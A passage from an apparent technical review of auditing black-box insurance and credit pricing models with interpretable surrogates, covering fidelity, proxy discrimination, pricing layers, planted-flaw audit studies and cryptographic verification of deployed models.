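Ma and Zhao treat a successful audit as a license for one fixed surrogate and one fixed population of candidates. Retraining the surrogate or changing the population ends the license. The same reasoning applies to individual prices. If a supervisor has shown that the surrogate and the black-box model disagree for at most 1% of customers, and a different kind of customer then replaces 9% of the customer base, the disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Picking the best of many candidates multiplies the possible increase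 by the number of candidates.

This is a worst case, and old licenses often held up better in the experiments. With 100 candidates to choose from, the guarantee became useless after a 3% change in the population, but the measured failure rate first exceeded its limit at a change of about 20%. Ma and Zhao recommend measuring again instead of assuming that an old result still holds, because nobody knows exactly how far a population has shifted in practice.

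Researchers tested license renewal on surrogates that predict how accurately different neural network designs classify images. Each license allowed a failure rate of up to 20% and took 120 checks to obtain. All 12 original licenses held. They then switched to two other image collections, which changed the correct answers, and renewed each license with another 120 checks. All 24 renewed licenses held. The surrogates' overall rank correlation with the correct answers was about the same before and after the switch, so this common measure did not reveal the change.

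Renewal should be easier in insurance. Ma and Zhao worry about the cost of checks because each one may be a laboratory experiment, but an insurer can check fidelity by running the black box and the surrogate on the same customer, which costs almost nothing. The insurer must use the black box's actual output, because Ma and Zhao prove that a procedure that counts a surrogate's own predictions as measurements can certify the wrong answer with complete confidence.

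### What a supervisor can test

A supervisor could test both models on a few real customers, moving one input at a time past its observed range, for example the power of the car from 200 to 400. This would show whether each model levels off or keeps rising, and where their predictions diverge. An insurer with access to its GBM can also list the last split for every input. The supervisor could also test a new make of car and pairs of familiar values that never occur together. It should choose the cases and the acceptable gap before seeing any predictions.

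The insurer can list what is impossible, such as more years of driving than a person's age allows, and report how many of the cases behind each partial dependence curve break these rules. That number can be large. When Burger generated artificial census records by adding random noise to real ones, 73% broke a physical limit, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not lower this figure, but drawing from similar real records reduced it to zero.

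A case can also obey every rule and still be very unusual. Burger looked for such cases by measuring each case's distance to the nearest real records, with a threshold meant to flag about 10% of real people. This check flagged 36% of the cases generated by LIME, a widely used tool for explaining single predictions. An insurer could run both checks on new applications and have an underwriter review those that fail, so that neither model sets the price alone.

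The insurer can recalculate fidelity every quarter on recent quotes, both overall and for each important group. If it reports each group's error and share of customers, the supervisor can use Burger's formula to estimate fidelity for a different mix of customers. In the earlier example with three age groups, the surrogate was within 5% of the black box for 60% of customers under 25 and for about 96% of the rest. If the under-25s grew from 5% of customers to 25%, the overall figure would drop from 94% to about 87%. This estimate assumes that new young customers resemble the existing ones, so the approval should have a fixed end date, after which the insurer has to measure again.

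## Can a surrogate reveal errors, unfair treatment or hidden inputs?

A supervisor who sees a surcharge for 19-year-olds in a surrogate's table will want to know whether 19-year-olds really cost more to insure. A surrogate trained only on the black box's predictions can't show this, because it contains no information about actual claims.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) solves this by training two readable models on data about the same people. One, the mimic, learns to reproduce the black box's scores, and the other to predict the real outcomes. Both models add up one curve per input, so for each input the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic's and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the black box probably overrates the risk. Other researchers had already used distillation in audits, but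 not to compare scores with outcomes. The method needs only a file of past cases, so it suits an auditor who can't query the black box.

The scores and outcomes first have to be on the same scale. A Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting ran from 0 to 500, but the actual risk hardly changed below 350 and then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues therefore stretched the scores to line up with the outcomes before training the mimic. This prevents an odd scale from looking like an error, but it can also hide a real error, such as a black box overstating everybody's risk by 20%.

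### Two known answers and one unknown

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a published rule for scoring whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The rule gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored stops with 40 inputs, the mimic recovered those weights and gave the other 37 inputs zero weight. This was an easy test, because the rule is a sum and an ordinary linear model reproduced it too.

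The Chicago score was a harder case. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used only 8. The mimic gave weight to those 8 and almost none to the others, which included race and sex. The unused inputs did help the outcome model predict shootings, so the mimic had learned what the score used and not just what predicts shootings.

Nobody outside the company knew the right answer for COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had obtained scores and outcomes from Broward County, Florida. The two models differed on several inputs:

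| Input | Risk according to the COMPAS mimic, compared with actual reoffending |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | About the same |
| Age 18 or 19 | Too low |
| Race | Too high for African Americans, too low for white defendants |
| Sex | Too high for women, too low for men |

These differences are leads to investigate. Only 19% of the people in the file were women and 3% were aged 18 to 20, so both models had little data on these groups. Tan and colleagues point out that past discrimination against African Americans may have biased the outcomes.

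The bigger problem is that the mimic was a poor copy. Its typical error was 2.0 points, enough to confuse a score of 5 with a 7. A linear model (2.1) and a random forest (2.0) did about as badly, which suggests that the mimic's simple form didn't cause the error. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data lowered the error only to 1.98. The most likely explanation is that COMPAS used information missing from the file.

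### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs, which checks whether the mimic and the outcome model make their largest errors on the same people. Suppose 20% of defendants are on probation, the black box adds 5 points for it, and the auditor's file doesn't record it. The mimic can do no better than add 1 point for everybody. If half of those on probation reoffend, compared with 10% of the others, the outcome model predicts an 18% chance of reoffending for everybody.

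| | Mimic's error | Outcome model's average error |
|---|---|---|
| On probation | 4 points | 0.50 |
| Not on probation | 1 point | 0.24 |

Both models do worse on the people on probation, and the correlation between their errors is 0.42. In the real data, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS. The correlation was at or very close to zero for the weapon rule, the Chicago score and an online lender's ratings.

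The test misses hidden inputs that are unrelated to real risk, which are the ones a supervisor would object to most. If people on probation reoffended no more often than others, the correlation would be zero, even though the black box still adds 5 points for being on probation. The test also fails if half of all defendants are on probation, because the mimic is then wrong by 2.5 points for everybody and the size of its error doesn't vary. Correlating the signed errors instead of their sizes would solve this second problem. A positive result isn't conclusive, since two models of the same form may both fit badly for the same unusual people.

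### Planted flaws

An auditor of a real system rarely knows its flaws in advance. So that they could check an audit's findings against known flaws, Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 stroke models and left another 8 with no planted flaw. Most of the flaws changed the prediction by 1 on the log-odds scale, enough to lower a risk of 50% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told that any had planted flaws.

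| Planted flaw | Example | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated subgroup | Predicted risk too low for women with a certain type of stroke | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Predicted risk drops suddenly above age 78 | 24 of 24 |

The AI auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three failures all involved the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. These results don't show how well the AI or the script would find an unexpected kind of flaw, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds the script had to look for, and the AI was instructed to look for the same three.

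The AI auditor also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to count, such as the small steps found in any tree-based model. The program found no basis for 15% of the checkable reports. Audits of clean models listed 17 problems on average, against 10 for flawed models, so a long list is not a sign of a faulty model. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so the order of the list was more helpful than its length.

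These results support direct queries more than surrogates. Liu and Yang did not test whether a person could find the flaws by reading the AI's long surrogates.

Fidelity did not reveal the flaws either. Liu and Yang report R² for each kind of model, grouping clean and flawed copies together. For the logistic regressions, the shorter surrogate, a conventional one like an analyst would fit, had an R² of at least 0.968 on every copy, including the six flawed ones. The lowest R² for any of the 32 models was 0.904, for a neural network.

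Whether a flaw shows up in a surrogate's table depends on the flaw's form. Reversing the effect of drowsiness in a logistic regression changes the sign of one coefficient. The analyst's surrogate has a term for drowsiness, so it can copy the flawed model just as well as the clean one, and a doctor would notice the wrong sign in the table. Another flaw lowered the risk for patients aged 65 or over who had both a speech disorder and partial loss of vision. The surrogate has no term for this combination, so the flaw doesn't appear in its table. Even missing the flaw entirely lowers R² only slightly, because it affects only 7% of patients. The flaw's variance is 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.065, so R² falls by about 0.03 if the model's log-odds have a variance of 2.

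The script found such subgroups by fitting a surrogate with only main effects to the model's predictions, then searching for combinations of up to three conditions where the model departed from that fit. An earlier version with a cruder search found none of the planted subgroups in a trial. An insurer could run the same search on its GBM, and a supervisor could test the insurer's review process by having someone plant errors in a copy of the GBM.

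Even a faithful description of an undamaged model contains a lot of noise. The AI listed 601 unexpected relationships in the undamaged models, but only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. An unexpected row in a surrogate's table may therefore reflect an error in the black box, a real pattern or an accident of the training data, and telling which requires outcome data.

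### How permitted inputs carry sex or race

Unfair treatment is harder to find than a wrong sign. A surrogate may omit an input that the black box uses, as maidrr did with sex in the Belgian portfolio. Even if the black box doesn't use sex, it may treat men and women differently through proxies such as occupation.

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tried to predict the sex of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers from their other data. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.65, meaning it would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the other data contain information about sex, but not that a credit model uses it to anybody's disadvantage, although they regard the result as proof of hidden bias. Their credit models approved men and women at similar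 rates. Failing to predict sex would prove little too, because another model might find a relationship that the first one missed, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give a formula for how a proxy works. A model that doesn't know a customer's group d, but predicts as accurately as possible from the other inputs x, charges

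price(x) = Σ (expected cost for x and d) × (probability of d given x)

The model implicitly estimates the group from the other inputs. Suppose claims cost €150 a year for drivers with good credit and €250 for drivers with poor credit, and 40% of all drivers have poor credit. In a district where 80% do, a model without credit scores as an input charges 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 150, or €230. With the overall 40%, the price would be €190. Everybody in the district, including drivers with good credit, pays 21% more because of their neighbours' credit.

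*A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) estimates the same difference for about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec. If an insurer removed the credit score from its inputs and changed nothing else, most customers would get a modest discount, but a minority could pay 15% to 30% too much. These figures describe that hypothetical case, not the insurer's actual prices.

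A difference in average price between groups doesn't prove that the model uses a proxy for group membership. If women drive less and the price depends on distance, women will pay less even if the model infers nothing about sex. Lindholm and colleagues therefore measure proxy effects separately from differences in average price. In real insurance data that included ethnicity, they found substantial proxy effects for one ethnic group. City St George's summary of the research, *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers*, attributes only part of that group's higher premiums to proxies.

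A GLM surrogate can't separate a district's real local risk from whatever the black box has inferred about the residents, because its row for the district combines the two. To separate them, someone has to estimate costs from claims data that include the protected characteristic.

### A surrogate that shows the wrong gap

A surrogate can also get the average difference between groups wrong, and even reverse it. Suppose a black box charges by occupation and doesn't use sex, and half of the customers are women:

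| Occupation | Share of women | Share of men | Black box's price | Surrogate's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 35% | 65% | €300 | €320 |
| Care | 45% | 5% | €360 | €320 |
| Trades | 20% | 30% | €450 | €450 |
| Average for women | | | €357 | €346 |
| Average for men | | | €348 | €359 |

The surrogate merges office and care workers because their prices are the closest, and gives both their average price of €320. The black box charges women €9 more than men on average, but in the surrogate's table women pay €13 less.

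Fidelity wouldn't reveal this. If other inputs, such as the car and the claims history, make prices vary with a standard deviation of €100, and the surrogate reproduces that variation perfectly, R² is about 0.96.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a general rule about such cases:

surrogate's gap − black box's gap = average error for women − average error for men

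The errors here are signed. In the example, the surrogate is on average €11 too low for women and €11 too high for men, so both sides equal −€22. Comparing only the size of the errors can miss an error in the gap between groups. A surrogate that is €10 too low for every woman and €10 too high for every man is equally accurate for both, but its gap is wrong by €20. A supervisor should therefore ask for the average signed error in each group.

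An auditor who knows the customers' sex can make the surrogate's average predictions for men and women match the black box's on the data used for the fit. The auditor does this by adding sex to the surrogate, even though the black box doesn't use it. This works because ordinary linear regression and a Poisson GLM with a log link both make the errors average zero within each category included in the model. However, the auditor has to fit the surrogate to the black box's predictions. Maidrr usually fits the GLM to actual claims, so each group's average would match its claims instead.

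The new row is easy to misread. In a linear surrogate with the merged occupations, it would show women paying about €22 more than men in the same category, although the black box has no such surcharge. The difference comes from the black box's higher price for care workers, who no longer have their own category in the surrogate. The race effect in the COMPAS mimic could arise the same way, with race standing in for inputs missing from the file.

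A flat curve for sex or race doesn't prove equal treatment either. If the surrogate had a separate row for each occupation, it would match the black box exactly and its row for sex would be zero, yet women would still pay €9 more on average. A flat curve can't rule out this kind of gap, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it also indicates whether a black box is biased without using race or sex. The Chicago mimic's flat curve for race therefore doesn't show whether average scores differ by race.

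### Fidelity by group

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much fidelity differs between groups when a readable model imitates a neural network. Fidelity here is the share of people for whom both models make the same yes-or-no prediction. The table shows how many percentage points the group with the lowest fidelity was below the overall fidelity.

| Prediction | Groups | Surrogate made of curves | Decision tree |
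|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Dying in intensive care | Sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Earning over $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gap was large for only one of the four predictions, so a supervisor can't assume that a problem is present or absent. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest. Giving minority groups more weight in the decision tree's training data did not reliably help.

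Newer studies also find differences between groups, though not for GLM surrogates of insurance prices. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for explaining the predictions of five language models. All six could reflect a model's behaviour less well for one gender than another, even when the training data were balanced. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites earlier work on health predictions in which explanations were less faithful for minority patients. That work attributed the difference to how few of these patients were in the training data.

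*Faithful to What?* reports the closest case to a GLM surrogate, an experiment on California house prices in which a linear model imitated a neural network. The linear model's fidelity was about 0.65 on ordinary data and in high-income areas, but 0.29 in low-income areas. Income isn't a protected characteristic in this experiment, but a surrogate that fails in low-income areas is likely to fail more often for any group concentrated there.

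*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) found a different kind of inequality in hybrid systems, which use a readable model for some cases and a black box for the rest. In the COMPAS data, these systems sent people from some racial groups to the black box more often than people from others. An insurer that used its GLM for simple customers and its GBM for the rest would need to check for the same pattern.

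### Testing the prices directly

An auditor with query access can measure a gap between groups by comparing the black box's own predictions, so a surrogate may be an unnecessary step. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate for a model that detects abusive language needed roughly 500 to 750 queries before its estimate of the gap matched the original model's. The researchers decided not to use the surrogate for the audit.

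In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analyzed the premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a Toyota Camry, in 923 zip codes. For each insurer, they fitted a regression with three inputs: the average cost of claims in the zip code, whether it is in Chicago, and whether most residents are non-white. Every insurer charged between $34 and $158 a year more in the mostly non-white zip codes.

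The regressions are themselves small surrogates, and bad ones by the usual standard, with an average R² of 0.44. They are still more useful for this question than the occupation table, which has an R² of 0.96, because Huang and Hooker included the group in the model. However, the result depends on the two other inputs. Insurers have objected that the average cost of claims is a poor substitute for their own estimates of risk, and legitimate factors missing from the data may explain some of the gap.

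Huang and Hooker also show that the usual margins of error are wrong for a regression or GLM fitted to a black box's output. The standard formula treats the differences between the regression's predictions and the black box's as random noise. But a pricing model always gives the same customer the same price, so the differences arise because the regression is too simple, and they can be larger for some groups than for others. The corrected margins were between 0.7 and 1.8 times the usual ones. A supervisor should not rely on the confidence intervals that standard software reports for a surrogate trained on predictions.

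The correction mattered more in their test for proxies. This test adds the racial make-up of the zip code to the regression and checks how much that changes the coefficient for local claims costs. A large change suggests that the cost variable was partly standing in for race. With the usual formula, the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the correction, the change was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the 10% threshold that Huang and Hooker chose.

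They also recommend reversing the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer can pass because the sample is too small to detect a gap. Under their rule, an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance, for example 5% of the average premium. It fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, and otherwise there is not enough information to decide.

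All these tests require data on who belongs to which group, and often nobody has recorded it. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages. Auditors therefore infer it from surnames and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines the errors this causes. If two groups are equally large and the inference is right for 80% of each, a true price gap of €50 will appear as €30, provided the mistakes are unrelated to price. An insurer with that gap could pass a test that allows up to €40, when it should fail.

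## Does the surrogate describe the system that is in use?

A surrogate can match a GBM perfectly and still be far from the prices customers pay, because the GBM's prediction is only one part of a price. *General insurance pricing practices*, a 2019 study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, divides most home and motor premiums into three parts: the expected cost of claims, the firm's costs, and a margin that the firm sets for the individual customer. A surrogate for the risk model covers only the expected cost of claims.

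### One quote from model to bill

Take an invented renewal quote for a driver who covers 6,000 km a year:

| Layer | What happens | Running figure |
|---|---|---|
| GBM as filed, true details | Predicts the cost of claims | €260 |
| Data preparation | Distance is missing from the record, so the software enters 15,000 km | €300 |
| Retraining | A newer version of the GBM is now in use | €320 |
| Manual rule | Adds 10% for a car that thieves often target | €352 |
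| Firm's costs | Add €60 | €412 |
| Margin | Adds €48, because this driver is likely to renew | €460 |
| No-claims discount | Takes off 20% | €368 |
| Price floor | Allows no renewal below €400 | €400 |

A supervisor who looks this driver up in the surrogate's table finds €260, but the bill is €400. The surrogate has no error, since it agrees exactly with the GBM that the insurer filed. A fidelity score wouldn't reveal that the distance was missing, because both models normally receive the record after the software has filled in a value.

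The later layers exist in practice. Mondaq (2019) reports that UK insurers set margins partly by how likely a customer was to renew or buy add-ons, and that more of them were capping those margins. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* found that firms raised prices every year for customers they expected to stay. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and together would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. A table of risk factors gives a new customer and a loyal one the same figure if their risks are the same. The FCA has since changed its rules, and its *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* reports that the reforms curbed this practice.

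An Australian insurer used a similar price floor. Its algorithm kept renewal premiums from falling below a certain point, so customers didn't receive all of their promised discounts, according to the deputy chair of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), quoted in CHOICE's *Insurance advices*. In the example above, the driver gets €60 off €460, or 13%, instead of 20%. The Federal Court fined the insurer A$40 million for misleading more than 600,000 customers between 2014 and 2019, according to Bright Law's *ASIC Report on insurance pricing promises*. Across multiple insurers, ASIC's *General insurers to repay consumers $815 million for broken pricing promises* counts more than 5.6 million overcharged consumers, and The New Daily's *‘Beyond disappointing’* (2023) attributes about A$379 million of the total repayments to practices such as price floors.

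An insurer could instead fit the surrogate to the final price, with years as a customer, sales channel and discounts among the inputs. This would cover all the layers, but a price floor creates an interaction between the discount and the price before it. Suppose half of the customers would pay €600 before any discount and the other half €450, and half of each group are entitled to 20% off. With a floor of €400, the discount lowers the price by 20% for the first group but only 11% for the second. A Poisson GLM without an interaction term estimates a 16% discount for both, which hides the fact that the second group doesn't get the full 20%.

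In an earlier review of 18 firms, the UK regulator, the FCA, compared the prices people paid with their risk premium and the cost of serving them, and looked at how the difference varied with years as a customer and sales channel. This more direct comparison doesn't need a surrogate, only the risk premium and the price for the same person.

### Several surrogates for one model

Even for a single, unchanging black box, an insurer can usually build several good surrogates. Suppose the black box charges

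price = 400 − 50 × age − 50 × driving experience

with both inputs measured in standard deviations from their average, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A surrogate that uses only age lowers the price by €95 per standard deviation, which is age's own €50 plus 0.9 of the €50 for experience. Its R² is 0.95. A surrogate that uses only experience has the same slope and the same R².

The two tables differ most for people who learned to drive late. For a driver whose age is one standard deviation above average and whose experience is one standard deviation below, the black box charges €400, but the age table shows €305 and the experience table shows €495. Each table suggests that the insurer ignores the other variable, and the insurer decides which table the supervisor sees.

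Equally accurate surrogates can attribute the output to entirely different inputs, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls the Rashomon effect. The same happens with models trained on real outcomes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined classifiers that were nearly as accurate as the best one but had different coefficients. On data about violent reoffending, some of these models contradicted the best model's prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people, so the choice of model mattered more for African Americans.

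A high R² doesn't show which table to believe. Burger recommends separately checking fidelity, whether the artificial cases are realistic, and how much the explanation changes when the sampling changes. An insurer could rebuild its surrogate with other samples, settings and sets of inputs, keep every version whose R² is at least, say, 0.9, and report the range of each coefficient. In the example, the effect of age would range from €0 to €95, so the supervisor would know not to rely on either table for that effect.

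Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a firm can arrange its explanations to mislead when its interests conflict with those of the person receiving them. A supervisor can reduce the firm's discretion by building the surrogate itself, or by fixing the inputs, sample and settings before anyone sees a result.

### Tying the surrogate to the system

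A supervisor's access determines what it can check. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (the whole model) and outside-the-box access (code, documentation, data and details of deployment). The paper points out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying components such as filters separately. A supervisor who sees only the €400 quote above can't tell whether it came from the GBM or the floor. White-box access to the GBM wouldn't reveal the floor either, because the floor isn't in the GBM's file, so the supervisor also needs the documentation.

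Five checks can connect a surrogate to the system in use:

| Check | What it proves | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that the supervisor chooses | What the system answered in those cases | Queries, preferably through the customers' own channel |
| Replay of logged decisions | That the archived models and rules reproduce past prices | Logs, archives and some customers' bills |
| Fingerprint of the model version | That two files are identical | The recorded fingerprint and the file to compare |
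| Re-scoring after each update | How much predictions and fidelity have changed on the tested cases | Predictions from the old and new versions |
| Cryptographic proof | That a stated calculation used a particular model | The proof and a public commitment |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes how to test whether a model uses a given input. The auditor sends the model pairs of cases that differ only in that input and looks for a pair with different answers. If 1% of all possible pairs would get different answers, about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding one.

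Explanations can make the search faster. For decision trees trained on credit data, random testing took between 176 and 905 queries on average, but only 17 to 54 when each answer came with the path that the case had taken through the tree. Yadav and colleagues note, however, that the auditor can't detect it if every answer comes from a model other than the one in use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently under test conditions. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. A supervisor could also request quotes as an ordinary customer would.

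In a **replay**, the supervisor picks past decisions and the insurer recalculates them with the data preparation, model and rules of that date. A replay of the quote that ended at €368 would show that the archive lacks the price floor. Because the insurer writes the log, the supervisor should compare some entries with bills that customers provide. A hash chain adds protection by storing in each record a short fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old record alters all the fingerprints after it. The supervisor has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint, or the insurer could recompute the chain.

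A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. Scaramuzza and colleagues compute a single hash from a model's weights, settings and lookup tables. Changing any of these, even by recalibrating the model, invalidates all earlier proofs. An insurer that wants the hash to cover its prices as well would have to include the rule for missing distances and the price floor.

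A matching fingerprint identifies the file that the supervisor received, but a firm could run a different file in production. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. One remedy is secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, to produce signed fingerprints of the weights and code running there. Users can then verify that their answers come from the audited model.

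A fingerprint changes completely whether the insurer corrects one number or retrains the whole model, so it doesn't show how much prices have moved. To measure that and check whether the surrogate still fits, the insurer has to run both versions and the surrogate on the same recent quotes. The size of the update alone doesn't determine the new fit. Suppose a surrogate has an R² of 0.96, so its typical error is 0.2 standard deviations, and an update typically moves predictions by 0.3 standard deviations. If the overall spread stays the same, the new typical error can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, which puts the surrogate's R² for the new version between 0.75 and 0.99.

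### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to artificial cases around it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The firm publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them.
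2. When a customer asks for an explanation, the firm and the customer each supply a random number. The two together determine the artificial cases, so the firm can't choose convenient ones.
3. The firm proves that the committed model made the predictions for these cases, and that the linear fit is very close to the best possible one. Proving that a fit is good takes less work than repeating the fitting inside the proof.

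With 300 artificial cases, the firm took up to 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and the customer took about 0.1 seconds to check it. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and the random forests had five or six trees, compared with 793 in the Norwegian GBM. The proof also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful or that the firm trained the model properly.

Later work covers other parts of the process. *ZKBoost* (2026) shows how to prove that an XGBoost model was trained by a stated procedure on a committed dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a firm commits to its model and training data. Auditors can then request any calculation on them, along with a proof of the result. In principle, that calculation could be fitting an entire GLM surrogate and computing its R².

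How long the proofs take depends on how the firm builds the surrogate. Scaramuzza and colleagues took 0.74 seconds to prove one credit score from a network with about 7,800 parameters. At that speed, proving one prediction for each of the 163,210 Belgian policyholders would take about 34 hours, which is tolerable if the insurer does it once per model version. Maidrr uses 12.7 million predictions to compute the partial dependence on age alone, and proving those would take about 109 days. A surrogate fitted to predictions for real policyholders would therefore be much faster to prove. The proofs also round the model's numbers, with a relative error of up to 0.1%, or €0.40 on a price of €400.

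A supervisor with the power to inspect the model may not need cryptographic proofs. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's premises, comparable to on-site nuclear inspections, or an interface that runs the auditor's code without releasing the weights. Either would let the supervisor recalculate the surrogate itself. The proofs are more useful to customers and consumer groups, who can't inspect the model.

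### When the input is text

Suppose a lender has a language model read application letters and recommend whether to approve each loan. A letter has no fixed list of columns from which to build a GLM table, but an auditor can create the columns by writing the letters:

1. Write a template with blanks for details such as income, type of employment and the applicant's name.
2. Fill in each blank at random, independently of the others, to produce perhaps 1,000 letters.
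3. Send every letter through the lender's complete system and record the decisions.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, to those decisions:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (permanent job) + b₂ × (high income) + b₃ × (woman's name)

Here p is the probability of approval, and the left side is its log-odds. If b₃ is −0.3, replacing a man's name with a woman's lowers a 50% chance of approval to 43%. The auditor assigned names and incomes independently, so the coefficient for the name doesn't pick up an effect of income, which it might if the data came from real customers.

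The resulting surrogate describes the system's behaviour on one template. It does not cover anything the auditor kept constant, such as spelling, tone or the order of the facts, and it includes interactions only if the auditor adds them. Repeating the test with several templates would show whether the effect of a name depends on the wording around it.

Some providers also reveal the probability of each possible answer. The auditor can then use ln P(yes) − ln P(no) as the outcome, which captures a drop from 80% to 60% even though the model would probably say yes in both cases. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses this measure, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models because their probabilities weren't available. For such models, an auditor can send each letter several times and count the approvals.

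*CertClaim* (2026), a study of services that write code, lists the parts of a language model service that the provider controls: the weights, sampling settings, reasoning mode, hidden instructions and numerical format. A change to any of them could alter the lender's decisions while the model's name stays the same. A provider may also answer with a different model from the one it advertises, which *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to detect from visible output. According to *CertClaim*, earlier tests either wrongly flagged honest providers after permitted changes or missed models derived from the advertised one.

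*IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on the provider's cooperation. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model and sends each answer with a commitment to the model's numerical outputs. An auditor posing as a user can then demand a proof for randomly chosen requests. A lender that rents its model can't set this up alone, but it can record the date and settings of each test and repeat the regression regularly.

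### Same answers, different reasons

Researchers who can't look inside a closed language model sometimes study an open one instead. *Surrogate Fidelity*, which a team at Meta published in June 2026, used eleven models from four families to test whether this works. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts. The team recorded each model's log-odds, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed, which is the sentence's attribution. They compared models by r², the squared correlation. Unlike the R² for surrogates, r² ignores differences in level and scale.

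| Questions | Agreement in predictions | Agreement in attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |

These are medians across pairs of models. Across all the tests, models agreed more in their predictions than in their attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Models that give the same answers may therefore base them on different parts of the text. Random variation explains little of this gap, because repeated measurements of the attributions agreed with an r² of at least 0.91.

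Among questions with the same correct answer (the lower rows), agreement in predictions is no longer clearly higher than agreement in attributions, and it is lower when both models are right. Much of the agreement in predictions over all questions arises because both models tend to give the right answer. Suppose two models' log-odds average +2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Over all questions, r² is 0.64 even if the two models' deviations from those averages are unrelated.

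A surrogate is more reliable for some texts than for others. One study used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other texts. Picking a sentence at random would have been right 29% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases.

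These stand-ins are independent models, not fitted to the closed model's output, so the numbers don't carry over to a GLM surrogate, but the same test can be used on one. A supervisor can change one input for a real customer in both the GBM and the surrogate, and compare the two changes in price. In the example with age and experience, the surrogate without age has an R² of 0.95, but raising a customer's age by one standard deviation lowers the black box's price by €50 and leaves the surrogate's price unchanged.

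## What do supervisors ask for, and would a surrogate meet it?

As of December 2026, most of what supervisors ask about black-box pricing and credit models comes from guidance rather than binding rules. An important exception is the US requirement to give refused credit applicants specific reasons. A GLM surrogate can help a firm answer many of the guidance's general questions, but it is a risky source of reasons for an individual refusal.

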